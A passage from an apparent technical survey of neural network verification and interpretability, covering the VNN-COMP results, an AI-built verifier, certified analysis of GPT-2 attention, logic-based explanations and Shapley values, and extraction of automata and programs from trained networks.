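It follows that, unless P equals NP, no complete verifier runs in polynomial time on every ReLU network. This worst-case result doesn't imply that the networks people train are hard to verify, and it doesn't apply to incomplete methods, which can be fast because they may return "unknown". Even 3-SAT problems encoded as verification problems are often manageable. The yearly verification competition includes 100 of them, with up to 100 variables each, and Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved them all in 2026.

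Networks that compute the same function can still differ in how hard they are to verify. The tool Relusplitter rewrites a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify, by replacing units whose on/off state is certain with units whose state is not. People can also make verification easier by training networks so that their bounds stay tight.

### The 2026 competition

The VNN-COMP competition is the best evidence of what verifiers can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools, and the 2026 competition had 13. The main track had 24 sets of problems, with 467 networks and 3,373 claims. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Each claim has a time limit, and a faster answer earns nothing extra.

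A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero. If an answer has less than about a 94% chance of being right, returning "unknown" therefore gives a higher expected score. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each set gets 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total.

| Tool | Score | Claims settled | Wrong answers |
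|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
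| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The winner settled 94% of the claims, proving 1,982 and refuting 1,182. SuperSimple's developer, Konstantin Kaulen, deliberately left out branch and bound, so it only looks for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds. It refuted 1,007 claims, nearly as many as the winner, but proved only 544. Branch and bound thus seems to matter much more for proofs than for refutations. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the people who proposed several of the image sets had removed claims that CROWN could prove by itself.

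### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. In the original experiments, checking a single rule could take days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 claims with a time limit of 116 seconds. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs.

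The two vision transformers in the competition have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 claims about them. These networks have two or three layers and label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Their designers also replaced one standard transformer operation with a simpler one to make verification feasible.

The difficulty of verifying a claim depends more on how much the permitted inputs can change the network's activations than on the network's size. Some of the VGG16 claims allow only one pixel to change, so only three numbers vary. Most of the network's ReLUs then stay on or off as they were for the original picture, which leaves few to split. Another set contains networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved it completely. By contrast, Kaulen assembled a set from much smaller image classifiers that were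 trained to be verifiable. When α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 claims about them, it ran out of time on 2,994. In the competition it settled 38 of the 60 claims that Kaulen selected, many of them for their difficulty.

In practice, memory limits the size of network that can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard implementations must fit the network's weights and the coefficients of all the bounding lines on one GPU. They adapt methods for training large models to spread the weights and coefficients over several GPUs.

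### Wrong answers

The last column of the table combines false verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples it found. This kind of error is harmless, since anyone who runs the network on such an input will see that it isn't a counterexample. A false "proved" is much more dangerous because there is no input to check.

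The competition detects a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample to the same claim. SobolBox shows how weak this test can be. It samples the network and answers "proved" if it estimates that no violation exists. Its developer says these answers are unsound, but SobolBox received only two penalties.

α,β-CROWN's developers created SoundnessBench to deal with this problem. Some of its 60 claims are false by construction, with counterexamples placed where gradient search has difficulty finding them. A tool with a bug in its bounds is therefore likely to report a proof that other tools can refute. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on this set, and α,β-CROWN gave one, for which it lost 17 points.

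No such check exists for the vision transformers. ACT reported proofs of all 200 claims there, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received no penalty. The proposers had removed nearly all the claims for which a strong attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. ACT also gave wrong answers on seven of the eight false claims in another set. Its perfect score on the transformers could reflect a real advance, but a bug seems more likely.

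### A verifier written by an AI

Vibecheck came second, less than 3% behind the winner. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, a programming agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It combines most of the methods described above, including zonotopes, optimised slopes and an optimiser for 0/1 variables, and adds a branch-and-bound program for GPUs that Wehbe and Bak think may be new. It beat tools that research groups had developed over several years, and it had the best score on SoundnessBench.

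This shows that an AI can quickly turn published methods into a competitive verifier. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers in testing, which is some evidence that its results can be trusted, but nobody has proved the program itself correct. Nobody has proved its main rivals, which people wrote, correct either. Verifiers could address this by outputting proofs that a separate program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a longer-term goal for the competition.

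### Attempts on language models

Attention is harder for these methods than ReLU because it multiplies queries by keys, both of which vary with the input, and because no finite number of splits makes its exponentials linear. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible kind of zonotope that can represent the products exactly in some architectures. It also uses the fact that attention weights add up to one. Suppose the bounds put the weights on three positions between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to be equal. But the first weight is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, so the second can be at most 0.3 if the weights add up to one, and the first position must get the most attention.

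Zhang and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads (separate attention calculations within a layer) in its first layer that respond to repeated words. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, Zhang and colleagues tried to certify that the position each head attends to most stays the same when every number in the sentence's embedding can change by up to 0.0005. They succeeded on all 60 sentences for one head, but on only one sentence for the other. The earlier work had given both heads the same label, so this difference adds to what was known about them.

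They also certify that the whole model's most likely next token stays the same under the permitted changes to the input. This result is weaker in two ways. First, beyond the first layer, the method approximates the model by a linear function. It estimates the maximum error of this approximation from samples and doubles it for safety, because the limit they can prove is much looser. Attacks found no counterexample, but the estimate is not a proof. Second, the permitted changes are only about 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The region around a sentence therefore contains no other sentence, and apart from the original, the guarantee covers only inputs that no user can type. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41% of cases, while attacks failed to break 91%. Each case took about 45 minutes.

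A different approach is to verify one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study the stand-in networks that researchers use to interpret language models. One common kind, the sparse autoencoder, reproduces the values at some point in the model using only a few active units at a time, to which people can attach labels. The claim has the form

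for every h in H: no entry of h differs from the same entry of S(h) by more than δ,

where S is the autoencoder and H is a set of values that can arise when somebody replaces words with synonyms. For an early layer of GPT-2 they proved this with δ below 1. This is not very tight, since swapping synonyms changes the model's own values by similar amounts. In later layers the gap grows, and attacks confirm that the growth is real and does not come from loose bounds. Retraining one autoencoder with verification in mind reduced the proven gap by about 90%.

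These proofs each cover a single layer. The bounds become useless when current verifiers carry the set of synonyms through all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff construct each H from values they observed when running the model on altered sentences. An untried sentence could produce values outside H. They hope to chain the layers together by proving that each layer's possible outputs fall within the set assumed for the next, but the sets are currently too small. NeuralSAT's developers are also working on a method for large GPT models, called ZonoGPT. Today's leading language models are thousands of times larger than GPT-2 small, and no useful guarantee for a whole model of that size is in sight.

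### How much "verified" explains

In the small network, the proof also explains the behaviour. The step y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) shows that the second unit cancels the growth of the first. Proofs for image classifiers have the same structure, but with hundreds or thousands of cases and a long list of coefficients in each, so reading one would teach a person almost nothing. The number of cases is also a poor measure of how complicated the behaviour is, since Relusplitter can increase it without changing what the network does.

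The verdict alone gives a guarantee and allows limited prediction within the permitted set. If a verifier proves that a classifier is robust around a picture, the classifier will give the same label to every slightly altered copy in that set. The verdict does not show which features of the picture led to that label, or how the network will treat a different picture.

Repeating the query with different thresholds can be more informative than a single verdict, because it can locate the threshold at which the claim stops being true. For the small network, this search would converge on 0.5. Ladner and Althoff used the same method to find the smallest δ they could prove.

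People often learn more from a refutation than from a proof because a refutation comes with an example. In the language benchmark safeNLP, the two leading tools refuted 662 of the 1,080 claims, so most of the boxes around sentences contain a point that the classifier gets wrong. Each point is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. The counterexamples for the ACAS Xu networks are easier to interpret. The competition's smaller second track included 50 claims that one of these networks is monotonic, and four tools refuted every one. Each refutation consists of two encounters between aircraft, described by distances, angles and speeds, which an engineer can compare directly.

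## Explaining a single decision by logic

A robustness proof treats every input feature alike. One can find out which features a particular decision depends on by querying a verifier repeatedly, letting different features vary each time.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Suppose a network f gives the input v the label c. An abductive explanation is a set X of features for which

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X, then f(x) = c,

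and from which no feature can be removed without making this false. It answers the question "why this label?", because the values of these features force the decision whatever the others do. A contrastive explanation answers "why not another label?". It is a set of features that can change the label when they alone change, again with nothing superfluous.

Take a unit with three inputs, each 0 or 1, that fires if 3a + 2b + c ≥ 4. When a = b = c = 1, the sum is 6 and the unit fires. If a and b stay at 1, the sum is at least 5 whatever c is. If a and c stay at 1, it is at least 4 whatever b is. If b and c stay at 1 but a changes, it falls to 3, which is below the threshold. The abductive explanations are therefore {a, b} and {a, c}. The contrastive explanations are {a} and {b, c}, because the unit stops firing if a is set to 0 or if b and c are both set to 0. Changing only b or only c does not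 stop it.

Every abductive explanation shares a feature with every contrastive one. Otherwise one could change the label by altering the contrastive features while keeping the abductive ones fixed, which would contradict the definition of an abductive explanation. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one feature from each contrastive explanation, and the same holds with the two kinds swapped. Here an abductive explanation must contain a, because {a} is a contrastive explanation, and either b or c, because {b, c} is another. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, trace this duality to Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults. They call a feature relevant if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation. By the duality, such a feature also occurs in at least one contrastive explanation.

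### The deletion algorithm

The simplest way to find an abductive explanation starts with every feature fixed and goes through them in some order. Each step lets one more feature vary, along with those already freed, and uses a verifier to check whether the decision can change. If it can, the feature goes back to its original value and becomes part of the explanation. Otherwise, the feature stays free. One pass is enough, because a feature that could change the decision when few others were free can still do so when more are.

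For the unit above, the order a, b, c gives:

1. Free a. The sum can fall to 3, so keep a.
2. Free b. The sum is at least 4, so b stays free.
3. Free c as well. The sum can fall to 3, so keep c.

The result is {a, c}. If the order is c, b, a, the algorithm frees c, then has to keep b and a, and returns {a, b}. Both answers are minimal, and which one the user sees depends only on the order.

This matters when somebody uses the explanation to judge a decision. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) suggests that such explanations could expose a biased skin-disease classifier, because the patient's skin tone would appear in them. But if skin tone were feature c, a developer could keep it out of the explanation by testing it first. The explanation {a, b} would still be correct, since a and b do force the decision for this patient, but it would not show that the classifier ignores skin tone. A safer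 check is to find which features occur in every explanation. A feature does if freeing it alone can change the decision, so the check takes one query per feature. In this example, only a occurs in every explanation. Showing that c is irrelevant would require ruling it out of all the explanations, and there can be a great many.

### The dispute over Shapley values

The most popular tool for explaining single decisions, SHAP, gives each feature a score instead. It builds on Shapley values, a 1950s method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Revealing the input's features one at a time, while those still hidden vary at random, changes the network's average output at each step. A feature's score is the change from revealing it, averaged over all possible orders. If all inputs are equally likely, the scores for the unit above are 0.46 for a and 0.08 each for b and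 c, which seems reasonable.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a tiny model where the scores look wrong. It has two inputs, p and q, and these outputs:

| | q = 0 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| p = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is p = q = 1, with output 1. Fixing p = 1 forces this output whatever the value of q, so the only abductive explanation is {p}. With nothing revealed, the average output is 0.75. Revealing p first raises it to 1, and revealing q then changes nothing. Revealing q first raises it to 1.25, and revealing p then lowers it to 1. Averaged over the two orders, p's effects of +0.25 and −0.25 give it a score of 0, while q's effects of +0.5 and 0 give it a score of 0.25.

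Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature has a larger score, ignoring signs, than a relevant one for at least one input. That percentage overstates how common the problem is, because one such input is enough to count the whole function. Out of about a million pairs of a function and an input, roughly 10% had the problem, and an irrelevant feature ranked first in fewer than 0.2%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of features.

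In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) try to rebut several objections from defenders of Shapley values. One is that the examples are artificial, so Huang and Marques-Silva tested two published decision trees, one for medical diagnosis and one for judging whether fruit is ripe, and found the fault on 20% and 17% of inputs. Another is that other versions of the score exist, such as those that compare the input with a fixed baseline. Huang and Marques-Silva say that these did even worse in initial experiments.

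The best objection is that the scores and the logical definition measure different things. When p is unknown, learning that q = 1 raises the expected output, and the score for q reflects this. The example is also consistent with the rule that a feature with no influence scores zero, since q does have influence when p = 0. Huang and Marques-Silva's best answer concerns what people use explanations for. They prove that a minimal change that flips a decision never involves an irrelevant feature. In the example, someone who wants a different output has to change p, but the scores point to q. So the mathematics of Shapley values is sound, but a score of zero does not show that a feature did not matter.

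In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values in explanation "fundamentally flawed", but in *The Explanation Game* (2025) they and Létoffé argued that Shapley values can be kept if one changes the quantity divided among the features. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) lists several alternatives from other groups. One simple repair is to give a set of features the value 1 if it forces the decision and 0 otherwise. Irrelevant features then always score zero, and relevant ones always score more than zero. For the table above, p gets 1 and q gets 0.

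It is unclear how much the dispute matters for large networks, where computing exact Shapley values is infeasible. SHAP approximates them, but Marques-Silva and Huang report little or no correlation between its output and the exact values where they could compare the two.

### Explanations of image classifiers

The original definition lets the free features take any value. Wu and colleagues considered this too coarse for images and allowed each free pixel to change only by up to ε. Their system, VeriX, runs the deletion algorithm with a complete verifier and tests the pixels in order of their effect on the network's confidence, starting with the smallest. For handwritten digits of 784 pixels, with ε at 5% of the brightness range, the explanations averaged 181 pixels and took about three minutes each. Testing the pixels in random order gave 294 pixels. With a faster but incomplete verifier,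 the average rose to 331, because the algorithm has to keep a pixel whenever the verifier returns "unknown". Such an explanation still guarantees the decision, but it may contain unnecessary pixels.

Some of the explanations were informative. Those for digits included many dark background pixels, because the network recognises a 2 partly by the absence of strokes that would make it a 0 or a 3. Each pixel in an explanation also comes with an altered picture that the network labels differently, which the verifier found when testing whether the pixel could be allowed to vary.

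Wu and colleagues also tested Anchors, a popular method without guarantees. They combined each of 100 digit explanations with 1,000 other pictures, and only 37 explanations kept the
 original label in every combination, so Anchors' explanations do not force the decision. However, this is not a fair comparison with VeriX, because VeriX's guarantee covers only changes of up to 5%.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of queries and the computation each one takes. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents VeriX+, which checks whether a whole batch of pixels can be freed at once and halves the batch if it can't. Pixels that pass the test separately cannot always be freed together. In the unit above, b and c each pass alone, but freeing both lets the sum fall to 3.

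*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error by limiting the combined effect of the pixels it frees. It uses linear bounds of the kind that CROWN computes to find the most each pixel can reduce the winning label's lead. It can free any set of pixels together if their maximum reductions add up to no more than the lead. The unit above exceeds its threshold by 2, and freeing a, b or c can reduce that margin by at most 3, 2 or 1 respectively, so FAME can free b or c but not both. With more than two labels, the set must stay within a separate limit for each wrong label. Finding the largest such set is NP-hard, but a greedy choice comes very close to it in practice. FAME then recomputes the bounds and repeats, and it can pass the remaining pixels to VeriX+.

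*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, a method that speeds up the queries themselves. Successive queries differ by only one or a few pixels, so FaVeX reuses the case splits from the previous proof. It also starts each search for a counterexample from the most promising image from the previous search and varies only the new pixels. On a network with 100 ReLUs that classifies traffic signs, this reduced the average time from 688 seconds to 30.

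| Method | Network | ε | Pixels in explanation | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | small, digits | 0.05 | 181 of 784 | 3 minutes |
| FAME with VeriX+ | 20 ReLUs, digits | 0.05 | 114 of 784 | 34 seconds |
| FaVeX | 20 ReLUs, digits | 0.1 | 71 of 784 | 21 seconds |
| FaVeX | about 25,000 ReLUs, digits | 0.25 | 255 of 784 | 10 minutes |
| FaVeX | about 230,000 ReLUs, digits | 0.25 | 457 of 784 | 74 minutes |

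The networks and values of ε differ between rows, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods, but they show how quickly the amount of computation grows. The last row is an average over only three pictures, and its network has 17 million parameters and was specially trained to be easier to verify.

With the definition used so far, FaVeX took about four hours per picture on that network and found no counterexamples. Every pixel in its explanations was there because the verifier had run out of time. De Palma and colleagues therefore changed the definition. When the verifier runs out of time on a pixel, FaVeX now marks it "unknown" and lets it vary in later queries. This makes counterexamples easier to find, and the 457 pixels now divide into 207 with a counterexample and 249 unknown. De Palma and colleagues regard the first group as more important, but this is only partly justified, because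 a pixel in that group may change the label only when unknown pixels change too. In their nine-feature illustration, one feature is free under the old definition but joins the "important" group under the new one.

### Guarding against one particular mistake

All these methods guard against every wrong label at once, although some mistakes are much worse than others. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, give the example of a stop sign that a classifier might confuse with a "no passing" sign or, far more dangerously, with a 60 km/h speed limit sign. Their method, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly they push the network towards the wrong label that most worries the user. It then uses binary search to find the largest number of pixels, taken in order from the top of this list, that can all vary by up to ε without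 that label scoring higher than the right one. For a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, this takes about twelve queries instead of thousands.

ViTaX lets the pixels in its explanation vary and fixes the rest, which is the reverse of an abductive explanation. It proves that even if these sensitive pixels change, the network will not score "60 km/h" above "stop", though it could still score "no passing" above "stop". ViTaX ranks the pixels with a heuristic, so the proof does not establish that the chosen pixels matter most.

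### Objections

We learn little from an explanation that includes most of the picture. FAME produced what Boumazouza and colleagues believe are the first formal explanations for a residual network, a deeper design with shortcuts between layers, on colour pictures of 1,024 pixels. They report two averages for the number of pixels it could free, 241 and 476, so on average between about half and three quarters of the picture remained in the explanation. The explanations are large partly because the bounds are loose, and better verifiers would tighten them. But even exact explanations can be large if the network depends on many pixels.

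The choice of ε causes a different problem. If ε is small, the explanation can be empty, as in one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a picture of a 0 in which every pixel is irrelevant when ε is 1%. More robust networks therefore tend to get less informative explanations. A larger ε lets the verifier choose pictures that no camera would take, and a pixel may then enter the explanation only because some pattern of noise involving it could change the network's answer. In tabular data, free features may likewise combine into an impossible case, such as a five-year-old with twenty years of work experience. One could restrict the query to realistic inputs, but nobody has a formula for realistic photographs.

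Even a small, exact explanation gives no information about the mechanism, because it is defined only in terms of inputs and outputs. A unit that fires if 2a + b + c ≥ 3 has different weights from the one above but makes the same decision on all eight inputs, so it has the same abductive and contrastive explanations. Two large networks that compute the same function also have identical explanations, even if they use entirely different algorithms.

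## Extracting an automaton or a program from a trained network

The explanations above each cover a single decision and do not show what algorithm the network uses. A more ambitious goal is to replace the whole network with a set of rules, an automaton or a short program that gives the same output on every input. People could read the replacement, and its properties would usually be easier to prove than those of the original network.

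### Rule extraction in the 1990s

Early work made the task easier by starting from rules. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) used a system called KBANN, which turns a set of roughly correct rules into a network, trains the network on examples, and extracts improved rules from it. The extraction step looks for groups of similar weights. Suppose a unit fires when its total input exceeds 3, and its three inputs, each 0 or 1, have weights 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0. Then it fires exactly when at least two inputs are on, which is a rule a person can read. The extracted rules were about as accurate as the network, and better than rules refined by methods that didn't use a network.

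Unlike KBANN's units, the hidden units of an ordinary network have no meanings assigned in advance. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented TREPAN, which therefore ignores the hidden units. It uses the network only to label inputs and grows a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the input, that imitates those labels. Craven and Shavlik measured success by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the tree and the network agree. They reported high fidelity and expected the method to scale to large networks. But the tree can refer only to the input features, so it is much more informative when they are a patient's age and blood pressure than when they are pixels.

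In 1996, Christian Omlin and Lee Giles extracted automata from networks that read sequences. They divided the range of each number in a network's internal state into equal intervals and treated every combination of intervals as one state of the automaton. They demonstrated this on networks with eight such numbers. With two intervals each, eight numbers give 256 combinations, but 50 numbers give about 10¹⁵.

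### The L* algorithm

L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, reconstructs an unknown automaton without using a fixed grid. The automaton reads strings and accepts or rejects them, and L* learns about it through two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the automaton accepts a particular string. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a counterexample, which is a string on which the two differ.

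L* relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which says that in the smallest automaton for a task, two strings lead to the same state exactly when every continuation has the same result after both. L* cannot test every continuation, so it keeps a short list of them and extends it when necessary.

L* records the answers to its queries in an observation table. Each row stands for a string, each column for a continuation, and each entry shows whether the automaton accepts the string followed by the continuation. The top rows represent the states found so far, and the bottom rows hold the same strings with one more symbol added. The table is closed if every bottom row matches some top row, so that every transition leads to a known state. If a bottom row has no match, L* moves its string to the top. The table is consistent if any two top strings with equal rows still have equal rows after the same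 symbol is added to both. If two strings fail this test, L* adds a column that separates them.

Suppose a network accepts strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s. L* starts with the empty string, written ε, as the only top row and the only column. The network accepts ε and 0 but rejects 1. The row for 1 matches no top row, so 1 moves to the top, and queries for 10 and 11 complete the table:

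| | String | Followed by ε |
|---|---|---|
| Top | ε | accept |
| Top | 1 | reject |
| Bottom | 0 | accept |
| Bottom | 10 | reject |
| Bottom | 11 | accept |

The table is now closed and consistent, and the rows for ε and 1 give the two states, "even" and "odd". The row for 0 equals the row for ε, and the row for 10 equals the row for 1, so reading a 0 does not change the state. Reading a 1 leads from "even" to "odd", and since the row for 11 equals the row for ε, another 1 leads back to "even". An equivalence query then confirms the machine.

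If the network instead accepted everything except strings with exactly one 1, these five answers would be the same and L* would propose the same machine. This time the equivalence query would return a counterexample such as 111, which the network accepts and the machine rejects. The machine wrongly treats 11 and ε as the same state, although the network accepts 111 and rejects 1. L* therefore adds a second column, "1", for the network's answer after one more 1 is appended. The row for 11 is now "accept, accept" and the row for ε is "accept, reject", so 11 becomes a third state and the next proposal is correct.

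The running time of L* grows polynomially with the number of states. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-hard, so being able to choose the queries makes a large difference.

### Automata from trained networks

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applies L* to recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers, called the hidden state, after each one. A membership query is easy to answer by running the network on the string. An exact equivalence query is probably intractable, so the paper uses an approximation.

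The method divides the network's possible hidden states into regions, starting with just one, and treats each region as a state of a second, rough automaton. A program then runs the rough automaton and the automaton proposed by L* on the same strings, shortest first. If the network classifies a string differently from the proposal, that string is a counterexample. Two strings may also lead to the same region but to different states of the proposal. Some continuation must then be accepted from one of those states and rejected from the other. The program runs the network on both strings with that continuation added, which shows either that the proposal is wrong or that the region is too coarse. If the region is too coarse, the program splits it. The search ends when the two automata agree. Every counterexample is genuine, because the network has classified it, but agreement between the two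 automata does not prove that either matches the network.

The method recovered all seven languages in a standard benchmark in under two seconds each. On networks trained to imitate random ten-state automata, it found small automata that agreed with the networks on over 99% of strings, even when the strings were 1,000 symbols long. Omlin and Giles's method ran for 1,000 seconds on the same networks without finishing, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

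The counterexamples were more surprising. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which don't contain an @. Random sampling for 400 seconds found no new counterexample. Another network, trained on about 44,600 strings to check that brackets balance, accepted an unbalanced string. Extraction failed for the email network. L* proposed a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and then ran out of time. L* has no tolerance for noise, so the automaton it builds must reproduce every irregularity in the network.

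Transformers have no hidden state that they update symbol by symbol. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) therefore first trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, consider that step unnecessary and use the values the transformer computes just before its output as the state. They extract Moore machines, which are automata whose states can have labels other than "accept" and "reject".

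Their one-layer transformers learned six of seven simple languages, except in one failed training run, and the method recovered the right machine whenever a transformer had learned the language. The seventh language, strings with an odd number of 1s, shows the weakness of an approximate equivalence query. The transformers could recognize it only on short strings and did no better than guessing on strings of 100 symbols. Yet for two of the three transformers, the method returned the correct two-state machine for the language, which overall agreed with the transformers only about half the time at that length. The search had evidently stopped before it reached the strings on which the transformers fail.

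In other cases, the extracted machine showed what a transformer had learned instead of the intended language. When Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on valid strings, such as strings of all 1s, the extracted machine had no state for invalid strings. It agreed perfectly with the transformers, which had zero accuracy on a test that included invalid strings.

### Testing a transformer for a map of Manhattan

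Researchers can also use the theory of automaton states to test a network without extracting an automaton. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride gives an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as "N" or "SW", and the street map determines which moves are legal. The map has 4,580 intersections, so the true automaton has about 21 million states, one for each pair of current position and destination.

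The usual test is whether the move the model rates most probable is legal. Vafa and colleagues show how weak this test is with a version of Connect-4 in which players just fill a board of seven columns. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Their own tests therefore use longer continuations, and count the model as allowing a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes routes to different states and looks at the shortest continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is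 the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

| Training routes | Legal next move | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with altered street lengths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| (True map) | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first column is rounded, and no model was perfect. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the same rate, looked much closer to the real one. When random detours replaced 1% of moves, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model was far more robust, and 74% of its routes were still valid when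 three quarters of its moves were replaced at random. Vafa and colleagues concluded that all the models were very far from recovering the street map.

For the random-walk model, this conclusion now looks wrong. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could tell from the model's internal values, with at least 90% accuracy, when the taxi was at a given intersection, and this held for 99.6% of intersections. They then overwrote the model's record of the taxi's position with a neighbouring intersection, and in 93% of 200 cases the model's next move was right for the new position. The model had also learned most of the connections between intersections. A separate signal encodes the direction of the destination, and removing it left the moves legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach.

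The errors come from how the model stores the map. It packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its internal space, so their representations overlap. On long rides far from the destination, which were very rare in training, the signal for the current position weakens, and the model may act as if the taxi were at another intersection. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test and found that the model located the taxi correctly after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed. Moving the destination further away lowered the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17, though the model still located the taxi correctly at the start of the continuations. Artificially strengthening the position signal raised the score on the original test from 0.52 to 0.69.

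Vafa and colleagues' tests still correctly showed that the model does not behave like the true automaton, but this does not imply that the model's map is incoherent. Their verdict of incoherence fits the shortest-path model better, because Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in that model.

Later training methods have improved the scores somewhat. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained the model to also predict its own next internal state, and found that adding layers helped much more than widening them. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression and better handling of detours when a model trained on shortest paths predicts several moves at once. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a follow-up to the taxi work by Vafa and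 other colleagues, found that models of the board game Othello tend to group positions by their legal next moves. The taxi model does this too, but Beckmann and colleagues found that this grouping makes it more robust, because when the model mistakes one intersection for another, a move that is legal at the wrong one is often legal at the right one.

### From weights to Python

An automaton with millions of states is no easier to read than a network. A program can be much shorter, because it can describe many states with a few variables. MIPS, which Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) presented in *Opening the AI black box*, is the method behind the verified adder that Tegmark described. It has four steps:

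1. Train recurrent networks of different sizes on a task and keep the smallest that reaches 100% test accuracy.
2. Simplify its weights with transformations that leave its behaviour unchanged, and round weights that are almost whole numbers.
3. Find clusters in the hidden states and work out which bits or integers they represent.
4. Search for the shortest formulas that reproduce the transitions between these values, and insert them into a Python loop.

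In the third step, for example, the hidden values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 all differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can represent the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states form four clusters, which represent two bits. MIPS turned this network into a program with the following core, where c and d are the current digits of the two numbers, b is the carry and a is the output digit:

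```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

The symbol ^ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. This method is the column-by-column addition that children learn at school, and nobody had programmed it into the network.

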